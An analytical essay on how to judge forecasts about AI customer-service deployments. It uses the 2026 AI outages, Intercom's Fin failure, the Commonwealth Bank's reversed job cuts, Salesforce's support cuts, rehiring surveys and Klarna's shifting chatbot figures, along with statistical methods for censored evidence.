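Claude produced errors for almost three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which copies the status record of Claude's developer, Anthropic. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre. OpenAI reported a routing error that kept some users out of ChatGPT from about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time until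 the company fixed it at about 8:17. OpenAI's status page later recorded a second period of errors.

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that the three services all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. This figure matches the time from the start of OpenAI's routing error to the end of Anthropic's outage, so it may include a period after the first fix when ChatGPT was working.

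Many companies plan to switch to a second AI supplier if the first one fails. This worked for Intercom in June 2025, when an outage at an AI provider caused 18 minutes of errors in its customer service agent, Fin, and Intercom moved Fin to another provider (IsDown, *Fin AI Agent degraded performance*, 2025). But a second supplier helps less if it depends on the same equipment as the first. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* points out that Anthropic rents a whole data centre from SpaceX, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" in September. Nobody has confirmed that the three companies' outages had a common cause.

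The outages also don't show whether any company left its customers without help. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes direct harm to people's ability to use the AI services, but people who lose access to ChatGPT may still be able to reach their bank. Anyone checking a forecast that a bank would leave its customers without help because it had no fallback needs evidence from the bank.

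An earlier failure at Intercom shows more clearly what can happen to customers. On 14 April 2026, Fin stopped answering customers in the US region for about an hour. Human agents could still pick up the written conversations by hand. When Fin started answering again, it could not pass customers to a human for another 40 minutes. According to Intercom's live updates, preserved in Pingoru's *[US Hosting] Fin is experiencing issues* (2026), Fin's voice agent also ended calls with an error message instead of handing them over. Those callers would have been cut off even if plenty of agents had been free.

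Intercom (2026) traced the fault to a database table it had created in 2018, whose record numbers could not go above about 2.1 billion. The table had worked for years, but that was no evidence about what would happen when the numbers ran out. The early sign was the latest record number, which was approaching the limit. Intercom had alarms for this on other tables, but not on this one. The emergency fix that got Fin working again also stopped it from creating reporting data, so a client looking only at its metrics might have found a gap where the data should have shown the worst service.

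Companies can test for a missing fallback before an outage happens. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main AI model from a workflow and checking that staff can finish the same task without waiting for engineers. A call centre could go further by switching off its AI for an hour and measuring how quickly the queue grows.

Suppose the AI normally finishes 700 of a retailer's 1,000 contacts an hour and staff finish the other 300. If the staff can handle at most 350 an hour, a 93-minute outage leaves about 1,000 contacts waiting. Once the AI returns, the staff can clear only 50 extra contacts an hour, so they need 20 hours to catch up. If they could handle 600 an hour, they would need about two hours. The AI could shorten the delay by answering some of the waiting customers, as Fin did after the April outage.

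### How silence should change the estimate

If a critic predicts a failure and it doesn't appear for a while, the forecast should seem less likely to be right. How much less likely depends on how soon the failure should have appeared.

Suppose 100 retailers have just automated their customer service, and 50 of them are heading for a serious failure. If a fifth of those failures show within a year, ten retailers will have visibly failed by then, and 40 of the other 90 will fail later. The probability that a retailer with a clean first year is heading for failure falls only from 50% to 44%. If four-fifths of the failures show within a year, 40 retailers will have visibly failed by then, and only ten of the other 60 will fail later, so the probability falls to 17%.

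In general, let p be the initial probability that the failure is coming, and F(t) the chance that it would have shown by time t if it is. After silence until t, the probability is

p(1 − F(t)) / (1 − pF(t))

The numerator is the chance that the failure is coming but hasn't shown yet. The denominator is the total chance of silence.

| Initial probability | After silence, if F = 0.2 | If F = 0.5 | If F = 0.8 |
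|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 64% |

Two people who both start at 50% can therefore interpret the same failure-free year correctly and still end up at 44% and 17%, because they disagree about when the failure would come.

F also depends on whether anyone would notice the failure. If half of all such failures never become public, F can't rise above 0.5, however long an outsider waits. A probability that starts at 50% then never falls below 33%.

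Past outages give a rough idea of F for a missing fallback. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* counted 22 ChatGPT incidents in the 12 months to 3 September 2026, lasting about an hour on average. Suppose two incidents a year at a company's AI supplier are long enough, and at busy enough times, to expose a missing fallback. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e⁻², or 86%. Someone who was 50% sure that the company would fail in this way should be about 12% sure after a year without such a failure.

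But incidents tend to cluster, so a year without any is more likely than calculated. An outage on 25 July 2026 was OpenAI's fourth incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). A better check is whether the company's AI supplier had a serious outage during the year. If it did and customers still reached a human quickly, the fallback was tested and worked. Without such an outage, the quiet year is no evidence about the fallback, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

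If a forecaster never states F, no amount of time without the failure can prove the forecast wrong. After one year without it, the forecaster can say that the harm takes two years, and after two that it takes five. Each answer sets F(t) close to zero for the time that has passed, which leaves p almost unchanged. Supporters of automation also leave F unstated when they say after six months that any problem "would have shown by now". They are assuming that F is already close to one and should say why.

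The forecaster doesn't need to know F precisely. A critic who thinks a failure is 50% likely could add that, if it is coming, there is a 20% chance of seeing it within one year, 50% within two and 80% within three. Multiplying each by p gives a 10% chance of a visible failure by the end of the first year, 25% by the end of the second and 40% by the end of the third. A judge can score each of these forecasts at its deadline. The critic may still be wrong about the timing, but can't change the timetable later to fit the result.

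### What one year can't show about year three

Statisticians call an observation *censored* if it stops before the event has happened. A deployment observed for one year without failing is censored at one year. It may fail in year three or never, and its record gives no direct evidence of which.

Cancer researchers face the same difficulty when they estimate how many patients are cured. In *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, Yuen and Musta (2026) explain that researchers can't distinguish a cured patient from one who will relapse after the study ends. If the study is too short, they count some future relapses as cures. Yuen and Musta propose treating a study as long enough when, for example, at most 1% of relapses would happen after it ends (F of at least 0.99 in the notation above). When researchers are unsure, Yuen and Musta recommend starting from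 the assumption that the study was too short, because wrongly assuming it was long enough is the more serious mistake.

Companies that automated earlier can provide indirect evidence about those that automated later. Suppose 40 retailers introduced AI three years ago and 60 did so one year ago, and 19 of the 100 have since had a serious failure. That 19% failure rate could still rise, because the 60 that started later have had only one year in which to fail.

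| Year after launch | Retailers under observation at the start | Failures during the year | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 38 | 6 | 16% |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 25% |

The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies the shares that survive each year: 95/100 × 32/38 × 24/32 = 60%. The estimated failure rate over three years is therefore 40%, about twice the simple count. This assumes that the newer retailers will fare like the older ones, but they might do better because they have newer AI and can learn from others' mistakes.

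A long run without failures can also mislead if the failures are due at a particular time. Yuen and Musta's test relies on the event not becoming more frequent towards the end of the period. That may be reasonable for some cancers, but it would be wrong for the phone company if most of its customers had signed up in the same month. Almost nobody would leave for nearly two years, and then many might leave together. Intercom's table had a similar pattern, with no failures until it reached a fixed limit. The judge has to know how the harm would happen before deciding that enough time has passed.

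### When the company changes course

A company may prevent a predicted failure by acting on the warning. Suppose a critic says there is a 60% chance that, by December, a retailer's customers will be waiting over an hour to reach a human. In September the retailer hires 100 more agents, and the long waits don't happen.

There is a good case for scoring the forecast as wrong, because the predicted failure did not happen and the critic could have allowed for managers responding. If averted failures counted as successful predictions, a critic could claim to have been right whenever a company hired anyone.

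On the other hand, this scoring penalizes useful warnings. The more persuasive critics are, the worse they score, so someone who cared only about the score would do better to keep quiet. It also leads people to believe the danger was never real, when the retailer may have avoided the failure only because it hired 100 people.

The critic can avoid much of this dispute by making two forecasts. The first gives the probability of long waits whatever the retailer does. The second gives the probability if the retailer adds no more than ten agents before December, and is void if the retailer adds more. In the example, the first forecast counts against the critic and the second is not scored.

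Voiding the forecasts for companies that change course can also distort the critic's record, because those companies may be the ones most likely to fail. Suppose the critic gives each of ten retailers a 60% chance of failure, and six would have failed if they had carried on. Four of those six notice that their queues are growing and hire more people. Of the six retailers that carry on, two fail. Only a third of the remaining forecasts came true, so the critic looks too pessimistic, although 60% was right for the whole group.

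A judge can check whether a warning was right by looking at similar cases in which nobody acted. Intercom reports that its monitoring led to over 300 database changes in two years to prevent problems like the one in April. Nobody can observe the failures those changes averted, but the table the alarms missed failed when it reached its limit, which is good evidence that the danger was real. Some of the changes may not have prevented an outage, since the tables involved may have been unimportant or years away from their limits. For the retailer, the closest equivalent would be competitors that had the same growing queues and did not hire.

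A change of course may also be what the critic predicted. Hiring 100 agents could fulfil a forecast that the retailer would have to restore its staff, but it could also prevent a forecast of long customer waits from coming true. Part of the disagreement over Klarna's change of course comes from confusing these two predictions.

### When the company replaces the AI

Companies often replace the AI model behind their customer service before a long-term forecast reaches its deadline. For example, a forecast that customers would keep failing to get replacement cards from Nubank's first card-delivery agent would have described a system the bank no longer used.

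One way to score such a forecast is to close it on the day the AI system is replaced. The critic studied that system and made a claim about its faults, so it seems unfair to judge the claim by how a different one performs. The critic also shouldn't get credit if the old system worked well and a careless upgrade caused the harm.

The opposing view is that customers deal with a company, whichever model it uses. Upgrades are foreseeable, and a critic who predicts trouble within three years should allow for them. If every upgrade invalidated the prediction, then for a company that changed models twice a year, predictions of failures that take longer than six months to appear could never be tested.

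Whether a prediction still applies after the company upgrades its AI depends on why the critic expected the failure. A prediction that the AI will misstate the refund policy depends heavily on the model, and a better model could remove the problem. But an upgrade has little to do with whether the company will lack experienced agents during an outage, so that prediction should still apply. The simplest solution is to write either "this version" or "whatever system the company uses" into the judging criteria.

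An old system's record may still say something about its replacement, but less than people tend to assume. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied this problem for software that has to be extremely reliable, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Suppose the old system failed in a known share a of cases, and an assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse. Without any other information, the highest average failure rate that the assessor should expect from the new system is

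1 − c(1 − a)

If the old system failed once in 1,000 cases and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse, the new system's chance of failure could be as high as about 10%. The figure is this high because it assumes that a worse system would fail every time. That is far too pessimistic for most chatbots, but it shows how much the old record's value depends on confidence in the upgrade.

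Littlewood and colleagues also found that even someone who is certain the new system is better can be too optimistic about it. In an invented example, a company thinks its old AI mishandled either 10% or 0.1% of refund requests, and considers the two equally likely. It applies the same two possibilities to the new AI, tests it on 50 requests and finds no errors. A system with a 10% error rate would pass that test only 0.5% of the time, so the company concludes the rate is almost certainly 0.1%, and its average estimate is 0.15%.

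But suppose the upgrade would have reduced a 10% error rate to 2% and left a 0.1% rate unchanged. The new AI is at least as good as the old one in either case, but the improvement makes any remaining fault harder to find, because a system with a 2% error rate passes the test 36% of the time. The average estimate after 50 correct answers should therefore be 0.63%, about four times as high as for the old AI.

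Replacements also distort comparisons between companies. A judge who treats a replaced system as censored on the day the company switched it off can rely on the Kaplan–Meier estimate only if the reason for the switch was unrelated to how close the system was to failing. Companies have good reason to replace systems that are going wrong. If ten retailers drop their AI after a rise in complaints and the judge treats them as censored, the estimated failure rate will be too low. The judge should therefore find out why each company made the switch and check how its complaints and repeat contacts changed in the months before.

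## What staff, tribunals, surveys and job figures add

Complaint records could show why a company replaced its AI system or hired more people, but outsiders rarely see them. Outsiders can instead use employees' accounts, companies' admissions in disputes, surveys of managers and figures on job losses. Employees often notice trouble first. A call-centre worker whose manager keeps offering overtime knows that there are still plenty of calls, even if head office has announced that an AI system is reducing them.

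### The Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In June 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia put an AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiries line. The bot identified callers, verified them and handled balance checks, according to MPA's *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe*. In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank planned to replace 45 of them with the bot. The bank said the bot had already reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

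That number looks too small to explain the cuts. Shared among 45 agents, 2,000 calls a week is about 44 each. If an agent spends 29 hours a week with customers, those calls would have to average 39 minutes to keep all 45 busy. At six minutes each, they would occupy only seven agents. The bot may also have shortened the remaining calls by verifying callers in advance, and the 2,000 would not include the time saved that way.

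Staff disputed the number. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says union members saw calls rising, while managers offered overtime and told team leaders to answer phones. The union also says the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

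The bank had reversed its decision by 21 August, after what iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* calls a three-week "review". It told the trade publication Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. It apologised to the employees, who could stay, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment. Rose reports in *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI* that the bank's chairman, Paul O'Malley, told shareholders in October, "We made a mistake".

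The bank's admission is narrower than many accounts of the case suggest.

| Claim | The bank | The union |
|---|---|---|
| The bank still needed the 45 roles | Admitted | Agreed |
| Staff were taking more calls | Not in its published statement, but newspapers report that it conceded this | Reported by members |
| The bot had not reduced calls | Not admitted | Alleged |
| The bank was using AI as a cover for cutting costs | Not admitted | Alleged |

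The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* and Investing.com's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) both report a concession on call volumes second-hand, relying on the Australian Financial Review. The union similarly says managers admitted they had not properly considered that calls would keep rising for months.

A rise in calls would not show that the bot had failed, because calls might have risen more without it. Suppose customers made 50,000 calls a week in May and would have made 55,000 a week in July without the bot. If the bot dealt with 2,000 of those, staff took 53,000. The bank could truthfully say that the bot had saved 2,000 calls a week, while agents truthfully reported taking 3,000 more than in May. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* concludes that the bot wasn't delivering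 the predicted reduction, but bases this on the union's account.

### Why the verdict came within weeks

The dispute was about whether the bank still needed 45 particular jobs, which is much easier to settle than whether AI will damage its service over several years. Call centres count calls as they arrive, and agents can see the queue, so evidence of the mistake appeared almost immediately. It also helped that the bank had given a specific reason for the cuts. If it had called them a restructuring, reports of overtime would not have contradicted it so directly.

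The tribunal put the bank under pressure to defend its figures. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the bank reversed its decision a few days before another hearing due on 25 August. The bank didn't wait for a ruling, so the reversal left no independent finding on how the bot had affected call volumes, only conflicting figures from the bank and the union.

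The bank could also reverse its decision cheaply, because the people it wanted back had only just learned they were losing their jobs. A year later, it would have had to recruit and train replacements, and might have preferred to accept longer queues.

A forecast that the bank would have to restore the 45 jobs would therefore have come true within about a month. A forecast that customers would wait longer would still lack evidence, because overtime and the team leaders may have kept the queue down. The case also probably doesn't count towards Gartner's rehiring forecast, because a company can't rehire people who haven't left.

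The restoration wasn't complete either. Kathryn Sullivan, one of the 45, had spent 25 years at the bank and helped train one of its chatbots. She told the October meeting that some of the jobs the bank offered back were different from the ones it had cut. The bank also kept cutting jobs. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that the bank expected to have cut 1,000 by the end of 2026. The article doesn't separate customer service from other work, or AI from offshoring, so the figure is weak evidence about whether the bank's bots have improved.

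### Salesforce's smaller support team

Salesforce cut far more support jobs, and almost all the public evidence about the result comes from Salesforce. In an interview covered by ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support staff* (2025), Benioff said he had reduced the support team from 9,000 to about 5,000. He said AI agents and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations over the same period, and their satisfaction scores were "about the same".

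The AI gets easier requests than the staff do, so if it were equally good, its scores should be higher than theirs, not similar. Benioff also had an obvious interest in the comparison, because Salesforce sells these AI agents under the name Agentforce. He was speaking a little over a month before the company's annual conference.

According to Salesforce's 2026 figures, reported by Ferrazzi and Smith, its support caseload fell by 8% in a year. If that fall and the staff cut cover roughly the same work, 56% of the staff handled 92% of the cases, or about 66% more cases each. AI that drafts replies and finds information could explain some of this, and the team may have had spare capacity before the cut. The two figures may also cover different periods or count different things. But the fall in cases cannot by itself explain why Salesforce needed 4,000 fewer people.

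By the end of 2025, some reports suggested that Salesforce was having doubts about large language models. In *Salesforce Shifts AI Strategy Following Major Support Cuts*, Sharma (2025) quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president: "All of us were more confident about large language models a year ago." Salesforce engineers had found that the models began to leave out instructions when given more than eight at once, and that irrelevant questions could lead the models off task.

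This is good evidence that the models were less reliable than Salesforce had expected, but weak evidence that the job cuts failed, because an executive can be less confident than a year ago and still think the AI is good enough for routine support. Sharma says Salesforce responded by adding fixed rules for steps that must always happen, and reports that it had frozen recruitment for routine support roles. It was hiring 6,000 people for sales and customer success, which is different work. Sharma also puts the support cuts at "nearly 4,500" in one place and at about 4,000 in another, which is a reason for some caution about the details.

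One of the new rules guarantees that customers receive a satisfaction survey. If the AI had sometimes failed to send it, perhaps in conversations where it stopped following its instructions, the AI's score in Benioff's comparison would have left out some of its worst work. Sharma doesn't say whether this happened in Salesforce's own support.

The Commonwealth Bank's employees could challenge its figures through a union and a tribunal. Nobody has tested Salesforce's figures in the same way. Salesforce's record is strong evidence against forecasts of a quick collapse or of a need to rebuild the old support team soon. It is not known whether customers with difficult problems now get worse help, and a single satisfaction score for all customers would not show this.

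### What managers told Gartner

Gartner's survey of 321 service leaders in the autumn of 2025 covers far more companies than the bank and the software company, which can't show on their own what is happening across the industry. Besides the 20% of leaders who had reduced agent numbers because of AI, 55% had stable staffing while handling more customers.

In April 2026 Gartner reported, presumably from the same survey, that 31% of leaders had made or planned layoffs. That figure can be higher than 20% because it includes leaders who were only planning layoffs up to March 2027. It would therefore be wrong to report that "31% have laid off agents because of AI".

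The 55% who reported stable staffing are harder to reconcile with the 63% who were shrinking their teams by not replacing people who left. These add up to 118%, so if both figures come from the same 321 people, at least 18% must have reported both. The 63%, like the 31%, may include leaders who only planned to shrink their teams. Or a leader who loses two agents out of 100 may still consider the team stable.

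The 20% is also a share of organisations, which may be very different from the share of jobs lost. Suppose 100 organisations have 50 agents each, and 20 of them cut five agents each. The industry has lost 2% of its jobs. If those 20 organisations instead had 2,000 agents each and cut 500 each, the industry would have lost 23%. The survey result would be 20% in both cases.

A sample of 321 is large enough to show that AI-related cuts were the exception in late 2025. If Gartner chose the leaders at random, the margin of error on the 20% figure is about four percentage points. But the survey is more than a year old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Gartner also asked the leaders about staffing, so the survey can't show whether customers of the companies that cut agents were better or worse off than other companies' customers.

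### The surveys behind the "AI boomerang"

In 2026, reporters began to use "AI boomerang" for companies that cut jobs because of AI and then hired again. The most specific figure comes from a survey of 2,000 hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026), citing Fast Company, reports that about 29% of the companies had rehired for the "exact same roles" they had eliminated.

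The wording differs between reports. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants ...*, says the managers hired people for the "same or similar work". A company could meet this looser test without restoring the old roles.

It is also unclear whether the 29% is a share of all the companies surveyed or only of those that had eliminated roles. TechSpot's wording suggests the first, but only companies that had eliminated roles could rehire for them. If 40% of the companies had cut jobs because of AI, the first reading would mean that nearly three-quarters of those companies had rehired, and the second that only about 12% of all companies had.

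The figure is even weaker evidence about customer service. Rehiring was most common in finance (44%), human resources (35%) and technology (32%). TechSpot places customer support "close behind", along with several other fields, but gives no number for it. Robert Half also earns money by finding staff for companies, so it has a reason to publicise the idea that they need people back. The managers' answers may still be true, and the reasons they gave are plausible. For example, 38% said they had underestimated how much human quality control the work would need.

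News articles can present predictions as findings. According to TechSpot's subheading, studies "find" that up to 50% of companies that replaced workers with AI are rehiring or regretting it, but the Forrester and Gartner figures of about half in the article are forecasts. ITPro's article on the Commonwealth Bank similarly refers to research that "found" half of companies intended to abandon plans to replace support staff by 2027. This looks like Gartner's forecast about abandoned plans, which was a prediction of what companies would do, not a survey of what they intended. Such articles are not fully separate evidence that the forecasts are coming true, because they partly repeat the forecasts.

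Payroll records avoid some of these problems. TechSpot also mentions data on 2.4 million workers at 142 companies, which showed a steady rise in rehiring. Such records can show that a former employee has returned, but not whether AI was the reason they left or came back. Bussewitz concludes that it is hard to know how common reversals are, partly because companies don't always announce them.

### What job totals can show

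Job totals can include changes that companies never announce. The Queenslander cites a union estimate that more than 10,000 Australian banking jobs disappeared in two years, many of them moved offshore or replaced by AI.

A national total like this falls when jobs move to another country, even if people there answer the same calls. A worldwide count of call-centre jobs would avoid this problem, but it could still fall because of weak demand or better websites.

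Any total also combines cuts and rehiring, so it can fall even when companies do a lot of rehiring. If they cut 100 jobs and later restore 30, the total falls by 70.

Call-centre employment can fall whether or not the AI helps customers. A centre needs fewer agents if the AI solves people's problems, but also if customers give up on the AI and stop calling. A critic who predicted job losses can therefore cite falling employment as support, but one who predicted worse service needs other evidence.

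### Does rehiring mean the AI failed?

Sometimes a company says that it rehired because its AI fell short. Klarna's chief executive said that the company's reliance on a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far. Bussewitz also reports that Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected. Without such an explanation, it is unclear whether rehiring means that the AI failed.

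A company that rehires agents may simply be growing. Suppose a retailer has 1,000 agents and a million contacts a month, and AI lets it reduce the team to 600. Sales then rise, contacts reach 1.5 million, and the retailer hires 200 people. It now has 5.3 agents for every 10,000 contacts, compared with six before sales rose and ten before the AI, even though a newspaper could report that it had restored half of the jobs it cut.

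New hires may also do new work. In Gartner's survey, 85% of leaders were giving agents additional tasks, and 42% were hiring for specialised roles such as automation analyst. If agents who used to track parcels now sell warranties, the company may need more agents even though the AI tracks parcels well.

Rehiring is harder to interpret when the new jobs are offshore. According to TechSpot, Forrester expects most companies that reverse AI layoffs to move the work to cheaper offshore labour. For example, a bank might dismiss 100 agents in Sydney, citing AI, and six months later hire 100 in Manila to answer the same calls. This would suggest that the AI couldn't do the work, but the bank may be pleased with the result and may have wanted cheaper staff all along. The rehiring would confirm a forecast that the bank would still need people, but not necessarily a forecast that it would regret the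 layoffs.

Job advertisements can mislead because a company may already have vacancies when it announces cuts. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* reports that the Commonwealth Bank had about 220 open frontline roles in retail banking when it announced its cuts. Someone searching its vacancies that day could have mistaken them for rehiring.

Rehiring is still some evidence of failure, because companies with bad service have an extra reason to hire. Suppose 100 companies cut agents because of AI, and service gets much worse at 40 of them. Of those 40, 20 rehire, while 15 of the other 60 rehire because of growth, new tasks or cheaper contracts.

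| | Service much worse | Service not much worse | Share with much worse service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company rehires | 20 | 15 | 57% |
| Company doesn't rehire | 20 | 45 | 31% |

Rehiring might be only weak evidence that a company's customer service became much worse. In an example with invented numbers, learning that the company has rehired staff raises the probability from 40% to 57%, while learning that it hasn't lowers it to 31%. The reason for the hiring and the number of agents per 10,000 contacts would both be more informative.

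A company with poor service may still choose not to rehire. Its customers may be tied to contracts, or the savings may exceed what it loses when customers leave. Managers may not want to admit to shareholders that they were wrong. The remaining staff can hide the shortage for a while by working longer hours. In early August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank had not restored any of the 45 jobs, and according to the union, team leaders were already answering the phones.

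## Klarna from 2024 to 2026: one record, several verdicts

Supporters of AI customer service cite a chatbot that did the work of 700 people at Klarna, which lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. Critics cite Klarna's chief executive, who admitted going too far. Both rely on the same short public record, most of which comes from Klarna itself.

### The first month

On 27 February 2024, a month after launching its AI assistant worldwide, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said that this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents, that satisfaction scores matched those of human agents, that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024. Klarna has since deleted the press release, according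 to *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026), but the same figures still appear in *Klarna*, a page by OpenAI, which supplies the AI model.

In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained two of the figures. Klarna employed no customer service agents itself. It used outside firms, and said it now needed a little over 2,000 of their agents instead of the usual 3,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for these firms in 2024 and what it now expected to pay them. Outsiders can't check such a saving without seeing the budget.

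The assistant took two-thirds of the chats but replaced less than a quarter of the agents. This is plausible because it took the easier chats, and the agents may also have answered phones and emails. If a full-time agent spends 125 hours a month with customers, 700 agents would have about 2.3 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Klarna could have claimed about 3,400 agents, more than it used in total, by multiplying the number of conversations by the 11 minutes that human chats used to last. But human agents handle several chats at once, so an 11-minute chat takes much less than 11 minutes of an agent's time.

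### An outsider tries the chatbot

Two days after the announcement, the technology writer Gergely Orosz published a test of the chatbot in The Pragmatic Engineer, *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024). He bought something through Klarna and asked the chatbot about it. It answered within 20 seconds, correctly gave the price, shop and date, and wrote good Hungarian. In 15 minutes of trying, Orosz couldn't get it to make anything up. It mostly repeated Klarna's help pages, and when he asked about something unrelated to shopping, it quickly passed him to a person.

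Orosz concluded that the chatbot was a well-built replacement for first-line support, the staff who answer basic questions. He didn't think this was revolutionary. A software engineer had told him that Citibank automated 95% of its phone support requests over two years from around 2008 and closed a 7,000-person call centre in Mexico.

Six months later, Orosz republished the article as an example of "hype versus reality". It contained the same test from February, so it isn't evidence of how well the chatbot worked in August.

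Orosz also judged the $40 million saving plausible, but his calculation seems wrong. He took 700 to be the number of agents on duty at any moment and tripled it to cover three shifts, which gave 2,100 lost jobs at about $19,000 each. Siemiatkowski's figures imply about 700 jobs in total, or $57,000 each. That seems high for outsourced work, though a supplier's price also covers managers, offices and software.

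### The "reversal" of May 2025

On 8 May 2025, Bloomberg published an interview in which Siemiatkowski said his cost-cutting had gone too far. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reproduces it. He said cost had been too dominant a factor and the result was "lower quality". Klarna was now recruiting people who would answer customers remotely and choose their own hours, so that any customer who wanted to reach a human could.

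The next day, Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that "the AI approach" had led to the lower quality. Bloomberg's article can be read that way, because Siemiatkowski's remark comes just after a passage about the chatbot. But Klarna had also outsourced more of its work during the same lean years. Siemiatkowski hoped the new recruits would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" at Klarna's suppliers, and his next sentence was about investing in "the quality of the human support". He may have been criticising the chatbot, the outsourced agents or both.

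The recruitment drive also started small, with two of the new agents working. A Klarna spokesperson called it "a small test" that didn't signal a reversal, according to Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work*.

On 16 May, the newsletter Big Technology published *Klarna CEO*, an interview by Kantrowitz (2025) in which Siemiatkowski said the headlines about a retreat were wrong. He said the AI was taking on more work and could now explain to customers why Klarna had turned them down for certain services, which it couldn't do at launch. He also admitted to a habit of promising in three months what would probably take three years.

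The two interviews are compatible, because a company can give its AI more chats while spending more on the people who handle the rest. The interviews conflict only if "lower quality" referred to the AI's answers, and even then the AI could have improved between them.

### Figures that changed and figures that didn't

Klarna gave Big Technology an updated set of results, which invites a comparison with the first month.

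| Measure | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly volume | 2.3 million conversations | 1.3 million "errands" |
| Equivalent full-time agents | 700 | About 800 |
| Share of customer service chats | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| Satisfaction score | Same as human agents | Same as human agents |
| Repeat inquiries | 25% fewer | 25% fewer |
| Time per customer | Under 2 minutes, against 11 | 2 minutes, against 11 |

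If an errand is the same as a conversation, the AI's volume fell by 43% while the work it replaced rose by 14%. Each errand would have to save 4.6 minutes of a human agent's time, twice as much as before. Harder requests could explain some of that increase. But a customer who chats twice about one missing refund might count as two conversations and one errand. At 1.8 conversations per errand, the volume wouldn't have fallen. Klarna gave no definition with either number, so this comparison can't support a critic who says use of the chatbot nearly halved or a supporter who says it grew.

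The unchanged figures are also odd, because the AI had supposedly moved on to harder requests, which should have affected at least the average time. The results may have stayed the same after rounding, or Klarna may have been restating its launch figures. In the second case, the May figures add no evidence about quality.

That month, the trade publication CX Dive reported an 82% improvement in response times. This is probably the old figure written as a percentage, since a fall from 11 minutes to two is a fall of 82%.

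### From late 2025 to late 2026

Klarna listed its shares in New York in September 2025. By then, according to The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), its finance chief was telling reporters that AI was "definitely not just a cost play".

In November, Klarna (2025) told investors on an earnings call that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, at "a saving of 60 million". It did not say what period the saving covered, whereas the 2024 figure was a forecast of extra profit in one year. If the saving was also for one year, it was 50% more than the forecast. If it was the total since the launch 20 months earlier, it was about $36 million a year, slightly less than the forecast.

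The earnings release that accompanied the call used another measure, revenue per employee, which Klarna (2025) credited AI with helping to triple since 2022. This figure is almost no evidence about customer service, because the agents the assistant replaced were never Klarna employees.

In mid-2026, stories about Klarna's flexible human staffing were still appearing. They seem to originate from Siemiatkowski's appearance on the 20VC podcast that February, though he had described the same scheme to Bloomberg nine months before the podcast. According to CX Dive, he said that Klarna was recruiting enthusiastic customers as part-time agents and that satisfaction with them was "through the roof". He gave no scores. He expected AI to become the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact to become a "VIP experience", though he also said that Klarna should offer a person to everyone who wants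 one.

Klarna's latest results offer little evidence about whether its AI customer service has failed. In its release for the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) wrote that it measures its progress in "transaction margin dollars", which are roughly what remains of revenue after credit losses and other costs of each transaction. The highlights of the November results in PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) are card spending, subscriptions and late payments, none of which concerns customer service.

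Future comparisons may be harder still. On the same day as PYMNTS's report, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage that shops and does paperwork for its users. Klarna calls it the "AI-assistant", which is almost the same name as its customer service chatbot. If Klarna later reports how many conversations its AI assistant has handled, readers will need to ask how many of them were customer service.

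### Errors in the retelling

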